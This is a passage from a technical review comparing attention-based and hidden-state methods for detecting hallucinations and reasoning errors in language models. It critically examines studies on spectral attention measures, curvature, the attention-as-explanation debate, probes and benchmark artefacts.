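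The method needs no trained probe, but it needs about 50 labelled proofs to set the threshold for each model. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B scored only 49 to 52% on three other models. The best measure also varies by model. Smoothness works best for Mistral-7B, which Noël attributes to the model's sliding-window attention. But the window is 4,096 tokens long and Noël reports typical proof lengths under 1,000, so the window excludes nothing in a typical proof. Smoothness also works best for Phi-3.5-mini, which has no such window.

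### Authorship, length and familiar text

Noël reports most results as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold classifies 93% of a balanced set correctly at d = 3 and 69% at d = 1. The best measure for each model has a d between 2.09 and 3.30.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect is largest for the simplest proofs, with a d of 6.69 for proofs with a single command and 1.31 for those with seven or more. A one-command proof contains little reasoning to measure, so the large effect there suggests that something else distinguishes the two groups. One candidate is how predictable the text is. The model's token probabilities separate the groups slightly better than the energy ratio does, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962. MiniF2F is public, so the models may have seen some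 of the human proofs in training.

Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compares 16 sound model-written proofs that Lean had rejected on technical grounds with 16 model-written proofs that contain real logical errors. Only the Fiedler value in the last layer, the one measure based purely on attention, reliably separates them (d = 1.30, p = 0.002). However, the 16 sound proofs come from the relabelled group, which the spectral method had already accepted, so some difference in spectral measures was likely from the start. Noël calls the result suggestive but not definitive.

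The second control keeps the author fixed. Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas, then compared them with the 154 intact ones in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Measure | Layer 6: intact | Layer 6: damaged | Last layer: intact | Last layer: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 0.455 | 0.433 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| Energy ratio | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.331 | 0.378 |
| Smoothness | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.646 | 0.627 |
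| Spectral entropy | 1.999 | 1.800 | 3.012 | 2.790 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, with effect sizes between 0.90 and 1.17. This is the better evidence that the measures respond to something other than authorship, but the effect is much smaller than in the main comparison, where the last-layer energy ratio differs by 0.118 between valid and invalid proofs. Damaging the proofs raised it by only 0.047. Authorship and more serious errors in the model-written proofs could each explain some of the remaining gap. Smoothness also changes in opposite directions in the two layers, contrary to Noël's statement that valid proofs are consistently smoother.

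The second control doesn't isolate logic either, because a wrong lemma also makes the text less predictable and deleting steps makes it shorter. Length can matter for spectral measures. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found that a measure based on the second eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.78 with length in GPT-2. Noël reports that accuracy stays between 91% and 98% across five bands of proof length, but doesn't give the share of valid proofs in each band. If most proofs in a band belong to one class, always guessing that class would also give high accuracy there.

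A third experiment, which Noël presents as an application, avoids the authorship problem more cleanly. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each MiniF2F problem, and each method picked one:

| How the proof was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 22.4% |
| Highest probability | 29.8% |
| Token entropy | 30.4% |
| Energy ratio | 34.2% |
| Energy ratio and probability combined | 37.1% |

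The same model wrote every attempt, so the energy ratio's large lead over random choice can't come from recognising human proofs. Its 4.4-point lead over probability is less certain. MiniF2F has 488 problems, so that lead is at most about one and a half standard errors if the two percentages are treated as independent. With Phi-3.5-mini, the lead was 6.6 points. These results support the energy ratio as a useful signal of validity, but the ratio uses hidden states, so the results don't show how much of that signal is in the attention maps.

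The effect is weaker for ordinary written mathematics. On 227 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, the best measure for Llama-3.2-1B was the Fiedler value, with an effect size of d = 0.78. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always guessing the more common class. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4%.

### What symmetrizing hides

Averaging a map with its transpose also discards the distinction between "token 2 attends to token 1" and "token 1 attends to token 2". Dahlem and colleagues turn this into a theorem about spectral detectors. They first divide each attention weight by the square root of the total its column receives, giving a matrix M. The theorem covers any score F that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2:

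F(M) = F(Mᵀ)

Swapping a matrix M with its transpose Mᵀ leaves their sum unchanged, and the two have the same singular values. A score that depends only on that sum or on the singular values therefore cannot distinguish an attention pattern from its exact reverse. This applies to all four of Noël's measures, because they use only the symmetrized attention map.

The theorem is correct, but it matters less for language models than it might seem, because their tokens never attend to later ones and so the direction of each link is already known. The original map can be recovered from W by doubling the links between different tokens and leaving the diagonal unchanged. After averaging over heads, the individual heads' maps can no longer be recovered because the average mixes them, but the direction of each link is still known.

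The more serious loss comes from reducing the graph to its eigenvalues, which stay the same however the tokens are numbered. After the earlier swap, token 3 gives 0.1 to token 1 and 0.6 to token 2. The graph now centres on token 2 instead of token 1, but it has the same three link weights, so the Fiedler value is still 0.42. If token 1 is the prompt, the lookback ratio would detect this change, which the Fiedler value misses.

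Dahlem and colleagues also apply the theorem to LapEigvals, describing its features as functions of symmetrized spectra, but Binkowski and colleagues define them differently. LapEigvals never symmetrizes the map, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of a triangular matrix. Under this definition, the example map has eigenvalues −0.23, −0.10 and 0, while its transpose has 0, 0.20 and 0.03, so LapEigvals distinguishes a map from its reverse. Dahlem and colleagues also say the lookback ratio doesn't depend on direction, but it does, because it is computed from rows and transposing a map turns its rows into columns.

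To find out whether the missing component would help predict hallucinations, Dahlem and colleagues measured the size of M's asymmetric part relative to the whole, which captures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction. After controlling for answer length, this measure usually predicted hallucinations only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.63. It reached 0.78 and 0.82 on HaluEval for two small models, but that result didn't replicate on newer models. Adding the measure to three symmetric features raised their AUROC by 0.012 on average.

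Dahlem and colleagues' connectivity results are more relevant to Noël's proposed general law that valid output requires a well-connected attention graph. They measured connectivity by estimating how weakly the two parts of each graph are connected at its weakest split. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers had *less* connected graphs than correct ones on HaluEval (d = −2.6), but slightly *more* connected graphs on MedHallu, a set of medical questions (d = 0.3). The HaluEval difference is probably inflated, since answer length alone separates hallucinated from correct answers there with an AUROC of 0.96. These are short factual answers rather than proofs, but a general law would have to cover them too.

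### Curvature and the first wrong step

The Fiedler value gives one number for a whole graph, which can't show where a solution went wrong. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested a measure that gives each link its own value and keeps its direction. They average a layer's attention over heads, remove each token's link to itself and convert every attention weight a to w = −ln a, so weak attention gives a large w. For a link from token i to an earlier token j, the directed Forman curvature is:

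F(i→j) = 2 − √wᵢⱼ × (Σ 1/√w over links into i + Σ 1/√w over links out of j)

The curvature is low when a link is weak compared with the links on either side of it. In the example, token 3 attends weakly to token 2 (0.1), which attends strongly to token 1 (0.7). These links have w = 2.30 and w = 0.36 respectively, and no later token attends to token 3, so the first link has F = 2 − 1.52 / 0.60, or about −0.54. After the swap that left the Fiedler value unchanged, the curvature of this link rises to 0.80.

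Low curvature doesn't by itself indicate an error. If all the weights are equal, a link with k neighbours has curvature 2 − k, so curvature falls as the text grows. Kim and colleagues therefore give a classifier the minimum, quartiles and maximum of the curvatures in every layer, a total of 140 or 160 numbers per step or token.

They used ProcessBench, in which experts marked the first wrong step in solutions by language models. Their 1,994 solutions come from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they checked each model's solutions using that model's own internal quantities. This removes the difference between human and model authors. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which the detector flags nothing and the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flags is the first wrong one. A detector that gets 50% on the first and 25% on the second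 scores 0.33.

Kim and colleagues added curvature to four detectors. One uses Noël's measures and the energy E in every layer. The other three use last-layer hidden states. A linear probe and a small neural network each read a step's final token, and ReProbe, a small transformer, reads every token in the step. Kim and colleagues also tried adding simpler attention features instead of curvature.

| Detector | Alone | With quantiles of w | With entropy, concentration and first-token weight | With curvature |
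|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral measures | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Hidden states, linear probe | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Hidden states, small network | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| Hidden states, ReProbe | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

Curvature clearly helps the spectral detector and ReProbe, with p-values of about 0.001 or less. The linear probe's gain of 0.008 has a p-value of 0.044, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing four detectors, and the small network's gain could easily be due to chance. The tests also treat 22 combinations of model and problem set as independent, even though some share the same problems. For ReProbe, simpler features provide about a third of the gain, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether curvature's advantage over those features could be due to chance.

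They suggest that ReProbe benefits most because it can use changes in curvature from token to token within a step. Another possible explanation is that curvature indicates how far into the solution a step is, since it depends on how many tokens come before and after a link, and errors may be more common at some points than at others. A control that added only the position and length of each step would help separate these explanations.

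## Whether an attention pattern shows what the model used

Suppose a model writes the wrong year for a bridge's opening, and one attention head gave the supplied leaflet unusually little weight when the model wrote it. A detector only needs the model to make more mistakes when this head gives the leaflet little weight. That correlation doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model didn't use the leaflet to produce the year, or the causal claim that it would have written a different year if the head had given the leaflet more weight. Most of the evidence for attention detectors supports only the correlation, but descriptions of the results often make the other two claims, as Chuang's thesis does when it attributes hallucinations to attention.

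### From a weight to a claim about use

An attention map shows what the model used only if four assumptions hold, and there is an objection to each:

- A large weight means a large contribution to the head's output. But a large weight on a short value vector adds little, as is often the case with the first token.
- The vector at a token's position contains that token's information. This is true only at the bottom of the model. After a few layers, the hidden state of the full stop after "1932" may contain the year, so a head could retrieve the year without attending to the year itself.
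- The information that a head retrieves reaches the answer. But many other heads and feed-forward networks add to the same hidden state, and later layers can cancel what one head contributed. The heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found to track logical validity, for example, had little consistent effect on the model's accuracy.
- The pattern accompanies errors because the model used the wrong information. But a shared cause would produce the same correlation. A hard question might spread the model's attention more widely and also make a mistake more likely, even if the spread itself did no harm.

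Attention can also stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to write a certain word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model wrote it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so opposite differences in individual heads could cancel out, but the overall pattern doesn't explain why the model obeyed some prompts and not others.

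### The 2019 dispute

Researchers had already argued about these assumptions in much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the words' hidden states in a single attention layer just before the output. Many papers displayed such a layer's weights as a heat map of the words responsible for a prediction.

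Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. In a recurrent network tested on film reviews, the weights' rank correlation with a gradient-based measure averaged only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient measure rose to about 0.65. This fits their suggestion that the recurrent network's hidden states mix information from many words, so the weight on a position doesn't apply only to the word there.

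They also argued that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they changed only a trained network's attention weights, separately for each text, and kept its hidden states and all its other parameters fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the network's score was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were common, but hard to find for medical records that indicated diabetes, probably because a few words decide those cases.

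Alternative attention weights are easy to find because many sets of weights give the same prediction. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of three words' values, which are 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a score of 1.5, and so do weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The film reviews average 179 tokens, each with its own weight. For a review of that length, the weights only have to sum to one and produce the same output number, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them without changing the prediction.

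Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network itself doesn't have this freedom. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the network was trained to work with it. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for individual texts, but no model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that several explanations might be plausible.

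Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the tasks needed attention by fixing all the attention weights at the same value. F1 on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task gives little evidence about whether they explain the model's predictions. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the attention weights varied considerably between these networks, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

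They then trained complete adversarial networks, rewarding each one for matching the original's predictions while using different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

On film reviews with λ = 0.001, the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.693. A single, consistently trained model can therefore predict as well as the original with very different attention weights.

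To find out whether the alternative weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
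| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights identify useful words, and the adversary's usually don't. But this test measures whether the highlighted words are informative, not whether the recurrent network took its information from those positions. The adversary could have moved information about "waste" into the hidden state of "was" and then attended to "was". Its weights would then accurately show which positions it used, but would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

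Finding different weights that give the same output therefore shows that the original weights weren't necessary for the prediction, but the network may still have used them to compute it. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes the model's actual computation. They concede that the adversarial weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

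Later work tried to improve on raw weights, for example by accounting for the length of the vectors they multiply. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts a more basic challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should make attention faithful when other methods already measure each input's importance. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes, both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments, and those experiments used networks with one attention layer directly before the output. In a language model, dozens of layers can separate a weight from the answer. Neither side tested whether attention predicts errors, so their results are not evidence against detectors that use attention.

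### Shuffling the reasoning

Researchers have more recently studied similar questions in language models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured attention from the final answer token to the reasoning trace, then shuffled the trace's sentences and measured again. If the attention hardly changes, they call it positional, meaning that it goes to that region of the text whatever is there. If it falls by at least seven percentage points, they call it semantic. They chose this cutoff after seeing the results.

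The table shows the measured percentages for the original and shuffled traces, with 50 examples per task:

| Task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 23 / 23 | 26 / 19 | 9 / 3 |
| Common sense | 25 / 22 | 35 / 21 | 7 / −2 |
| Science questions | 28 / 22 | 33 / 21 | 13 / 1 |
| Sentiment | 25 / 22 | 32 / 21 | 26 / 7 |
| Medical questions | 32 / 30 | 28 / 23 | 14 / 10 |

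After shuffling, at least 79% of the measured attention remains in the smallest model, and 60 to 82% remains in Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model has the largest single gap, 19 points on sentiment, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to its training for reasoning. But its average gap over the five tasks is 9.8 points, about the same as Qwen3-8B's 10.0, so the table doesn't show a general advantage for the reasoning model. The measure is also unclear. They call the figures an "attention drop" without defining the term, and one figure is negative, which a share of attention can't be.

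Even with a clearer measure, shuffling wouldn't separate position from content, because a shuffled trace still contains every sentence. If a head attends to the sentence that gives the total because of its content, it can attend to that sentence in its new place, and the attention to the trace as a whole stays the same. A small gap between the original and shuffled traces could therefore come from a head whose attention doesn't depend on content or from one whose attention depends entirely on it. Replacing the sentences with unrelated ones of the same length would be a better test.

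The paper's own behavioural test shows that a model can use text even when its attention is positional. Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the attention gap on maths problems was zero, yet 55% of removals changed the answer. The test changes what the model reads, so it gives much more direct evidence of use than the attention figures do. It can still miss some use. If two sentences state the same result, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both.

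### The right value behind a wrong answer

A model may also give the wrong answer after attention has delivered the right information. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues call such failures procedural hallucinations in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). In their main task, a prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. The model must choose from about 50 words and often picks the more recent value, "banana".

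The researchers took the cases where Qwen2.5-3B had chosen a wrong word and trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state to predict the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe was correct 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, it was correct 39% of the time. On a harder task, in which the prompt repeatedly changes the value of one key and asks for the original, the probe was correct 35% of the time with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

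Karim and colleagues describe the gap with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the right value V, the final hidden state H and the model's choice Y:

available information: I(V; H)

used information: I(V; Y)

The model computes Y from H, so the used information can't exceed the available information. At 256 tokens, the model's preferred candidate was right in 25.5% of all cases, which implies at least 0.45 units of used information out of a possible 3.9. The same formula gives 2.32 units for the probe's accuracy. The authors note that this comparison is rough because the probe's accuracy was measured only on the model's errors.

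Only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, so when the probe recovered the right value at the final position, attention must have brought it there. An attention map showing this transfer would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model based its answer on that value.

Karim and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one. Copying the output of late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late feed-forward networks pushed the model away from it. Despite the paper's title, this suggests that some of the failure happens after the attention step.

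In another intervention, the researchers repeated the right value every 128 tokens in the later filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can therefore answer when the value is nearby, but a tendency to copy the most recent value would produce the same improvement. The researchers designed controls that repeat a wrong value or only the format, but they don't report the results from these controls. Most of the experiments use artificial tasks and models with two or three billion parameters.

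### Attention to reasoning that makes no difference

Latent-reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps in hidden states instead of writing them down, also show a gap between what they attend to and what they use. Before answering, such a model processes a few extra positions, called thoughts, usually by feeding each hidden state back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, in models built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

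They compared these with two controls. One replaces the fed-back hidden states with fixed, learned tokens. The other is a version of Coconut that sometimes trains on the stages of its curriculum out of order. The researchers measured how much the token just before the answer attends to the thoughts, averaged over all heads and layers, then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again. These are the GPT-2 results:

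| Model | Attention to thoughts, graph task | Graph accuracy: with / without thoughts | Arithmetic accuracy: with / without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | high | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
| Coconut | low | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | high | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| CODI | low | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |

On the graph task, which requires following a chain of links, the learned-token model attends strongly to its thoughts but does just as well without them. On arithmetic, all four models attend considerably to their thoughts, yet removing the thoughts lowers Coconut's score by 28 points and raises the mixed-curriculum version's score by 8. Even ordinary GPT-2 models with no training in latent reasoning attend significantly to thought positions that the researchers inserted.

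The mixed-curriculum model also shows that using a thought isn't the same as needing it. Aswal and colleagues ran it on a different problem, then restored only the thoughts from the original run. This strongly moved its output back towards the original answer, so the thoughts clearly influence the answer when they are present, even though the model is more accurate without them. (In the Llama version, removing them lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%, so the improvement isn't general.)

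Aswal and colleagues treat influence as a matter of degree. On the graph task, large changes along the thoughts' most sensitive directions could still flip answers in some models that didn't need the thoughts. They caution that such interventions can put a model into states it would never reach on its own. Their attention measure also averages over every head, which could hide a few heads whose attention does track influence.

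### Hidden states have the same problem

A hidden-state probe can also predict errors without revealing their cause. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise maths solutions that end in a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the last token of the trace reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The AUROC was lower for some other models, at 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B.

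In a smaller test with 89 problems, a probe on the first reasoning step alone scored 0.79, while a word-frequency classifier given the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally before they appear in the text. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the text classifier wasn't given, so the probe may partly be picking up how hard the question is.

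To check whether the error score only reflected problem difficulty, the researchers compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the score. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. This check used whole solutions, so it doesn't show what the first-step probe detects.

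They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

- Subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation raised accuracy by at most 3 points in the 3B model and 4 points in the 7B model. The strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88% of the problems.
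- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers triggered retries using the true answers, accuracy rose by only 1 point.
- Blending in equal parts of the hidden states from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but their evidence for "not causal" is weaker than their evidence for "diagnostic". Choosing among finished solutions changes nothing inside the model, so it tests only prediction. Blending hidden states from two different texts can disrupt the whole computation, so a failure there doesn't show what the error direction does. In the same patching experiments, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the gain may be only two problems, because all the 7B accuracies in that experiment match fractions of 15. These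 experiments show that the signal is hard to use for repairs, but they leave open whether it contributes to the errors.

### What a detector and an explanation each need

A detector needs to predict errors on new examples, which it can do without measuring their cause. But if it relies on a side effect of errors, it works only while errors continue to have that side effect. A probe can also raise its AUROC across many problems by recognising the hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among several solutions to the same problem. That may be why a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 did little better than chance at choosing.

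Showing that low attention to a document causes unsupported answers requires an intervention. Researchers could increase the document's share of attention in the heads that the lookback detector relies on, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and check whether an invented phrase becomes a supported one. They would also need to make the same change in randomly chosen heads for comparison. Guided decoding doesn't test this because it selects among candidate texts without changing the attention that produced them. StepFlow comes closer, but it changes more than the attention weights, so its gains can't be attributed to those weights alone.

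The altered weights should also be ones the model could plausibly produce. The main objection to the 2019 experiments was that they didn't meet this condition. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because another head could also have supplied it. Researchers would have to stop both heads from supplying it to find out.

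## Attention features against hidden-state probes on clean inputs

A detector that only has to predict errors can use attention maps, hidden states or both. A fair comparison needs the same texts, the same labels and equal care in training. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, attention and hidden-state detectors scored nearly the same on predefined spans, and the same-task scores on windows probably benefited from overlap between training and test text. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, reused Chuang and colleagues' labels but kept the training and test texts fully separate and tuned every detector on validation data.

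### Attention and hidden states in one graph

Frasca and colleagues' detector, CHARM, is a neural network that runs on the attention graph. Each token is a node, and its initial vector holds the attention weights the token gives itself, one per head. Two tokens are linked if the attention weight between them is above 0.05 in at least one head, and the link carries that pair's weights. In every round, the network computes a message for each link from the two tokens' current vectors, the link's weights and a marker for whether the link leads to the prompt or to the response. Each token then combines the messages from the tokens it attends to and uses them to update its vector. One round is enough to approximate the lookback ratio if the graph keeps its weak links. A second version adds each token's hidden state from layer 24.

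The table shows AUROCs. The answers and summaries come from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and each token has a label. The other three datasets contain whole responses from Mistral-7B and test correctness, not grounding. WinoBias tests whether a model resolves pronouns correctly or follows stereotypes. Every detector except CHARM is a logistic regression.

| Detector | Answers | Summaries | Films | WinoBias | Maths |
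|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| Laplacian values | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM, attention and layer 24 | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

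Among the simple probes, the layer 24 probe scores slightly higher than the lookback ratios on answers but lower on summaries. On the three correctness datasets, it scores 0.025 to 0.041 higher than the Laplacian values. The hidden-state scores on answers and summaries are far below the 0.95 to 0.97 that Chuang and colleagues measured on windows. This gap supports the suspicion of overlap, although labelling single tokens is also a different task from labelling windows.

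CHARM with attention alone beats every hidden-state probe on answers, summaries and films. But this comparison favours attention, because CHARM is a multi-layer network that takes input from every layer of the language model, while each hidden-state probe is linear and uses one layer.

A more even test is to add hidden states to CHARM's inputs, which lowered AUROC by 0.026 on answers and 0.045 on summaries but raised it by 0.074 on WinoBias and 0.043 on maths. Extra inputs can't remove information, so the drops must come from training. Frasca and colleagues suggest that attention already carries most of the signal on the contextual tasks, and that the network fits spurious patterns in the hidden states. The two groups of datasets also differ in the model used and in whether labels apply to tokens or whole responses, so the type of error may not be the only reason for the difference.

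In another test, the researchers replaced the graph with a network that processes each token separately. The AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on summaries, but only from 0.817 to 0.806 on maths, where the best version of CHARM used layer 32. They take this as evidence that the graph structure matters. But the links carry all the attention weights between different tokens, so removing them also removes most of the attention data. Keeping the weights but scrambling which tokens they connect would test the structure alone.

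Weak links seem to matter little. On the answers, raising the cutoff from 0.001 to 0.05 shrank the average graph from about 198,000 links to 15,000 without hurting detection.

### Layers, heads and averages

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found a much larger advantage for hidden states. Using three models that answer questions about images, they tested the assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when attention focuses sharply on one part of the image. For each layer, they averaged attention over all heads and answer tokens, then measured its entropy and the number of separate regions it covered. Across 3,090 examples, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions.

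One reason is that attention can be focused when the answer is wrong and scattered when it is right. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention was sharply focused on the relevant object in about 15% of the errors examined. It was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly because the question concerned the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. The models still rely on the regions they attend to, since hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

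The researchers also trained probes on POPE, a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. These are the results for LLaVA:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.504 |
| Number of attention regions | 0.501 |
| Linear probe on the final layer's hidden state | 0.620 |
| Trained probe on attention from all 32 layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
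| Hidden-state probe on the best layer | 0.956 |

In these results, the attention probe beats the final-layer probe but loses to the best-layer probe. The choice of layer may not explain the whole gap between the two hidden-state probes. Mann and colleagues don't state which layer gave the 0.956 score, but they recommend layer 31 for LLaVA, which is its last layer. If the best-layer probe also used that layer, the gap must come from something else, such as a difference in training.

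Having many parameters and little data also handicapped the attention probe. It took 18,432 inputs, one for each of 576 image patches in each layer of the model, and its first layer alone had almost 19 million parameters to fit on at most 1,000 questions. Its inputs were also averaged over heads, which mixed informative heads with uninformative ones. The researchers rescaled the attention on the image to sum to one before computing the entropy and the number of regions, so neither measure could reflect how much attention the image got compared with the text. The near-zero correlations therefore don't rule out features that measure this balance, which is the closest equivalent of the lookback ratio. *HALMES* (2026) uses it, along with separate measures of attention to the prompt and to the generated text.

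The hidden-state advantage also varies. On POPE, the best-layer probe scored 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Across four benchmarks and three models, the probe beat the model's own output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons.

Text-only models show a similar gap, with similar problems in the comparison. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compressed the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to four bits each, which lets them run on a consumer graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, half with true answers and half with false ones, all supplied by the benchmark. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models:

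| Dataset | Linear probe, best layer | Attention entropy, best of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |

The hidden-state probe beats attention entropy in all 12 comparisons, but it was trained on labels and had thousands of inputs, while attention entropy was a single number computed without training. Aiersilan recorded the entropy of every head and then averaged them. Van Dijk's trained probe, which kept the heads separate, nearly matched LapEigvals on TriviaQA, so a probe trained on the separate entropies might have done much better here too.

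Some of the hidden-state scores are probably too high. Aiersilan reports whichever layer scored best, apparently on the 80 test examples themselves. The 200 true statements in the synthetic set come from only 78 facts, so many must be repeats or rewordings, and some of these are probably in both the training and test data.

Hidden states can look like the weaker signal when they are summarized differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, found that attention entropy was higher for hallucinated text on both of their datasets, while average hidden-state values were about the same for good and hallucinated text. An average over thousands of dimensions can hide a direction that a trained probe would find. The paper's "lookback ratio" separated the two groups on news summaries but not on HaluEval. As printed, though, this ratio is the share of a token's attention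 that goes to earlier tokens, which is just one minus the token's attention to itself.

The choice of layer may also have weakened the hidden-state baselines in papers on attention detectors. Chuang and colleagues, Frasca and colleagues, and Matys and colleagues mainly used the last layer and the layers four and eight below it. In the CHARM experiments, the lowest of these three layers was best or tied for best on four of the five datasets. In the two 32-layer models Aiersilan tested, the best linear probes on the three established benchmarks used even lower layers, from 13 to 18.

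### Clues in the benchmark

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that many high detection scores come from flaws in the benchmarks. They tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors on 11 other models. Four of the benchmarks, including HaluEval, supply the answers and put both the correct and the hallucinated one in the prompt.

Their control uses no information from inside the model. It converts texts into word counts, giving rare words more weight, then measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

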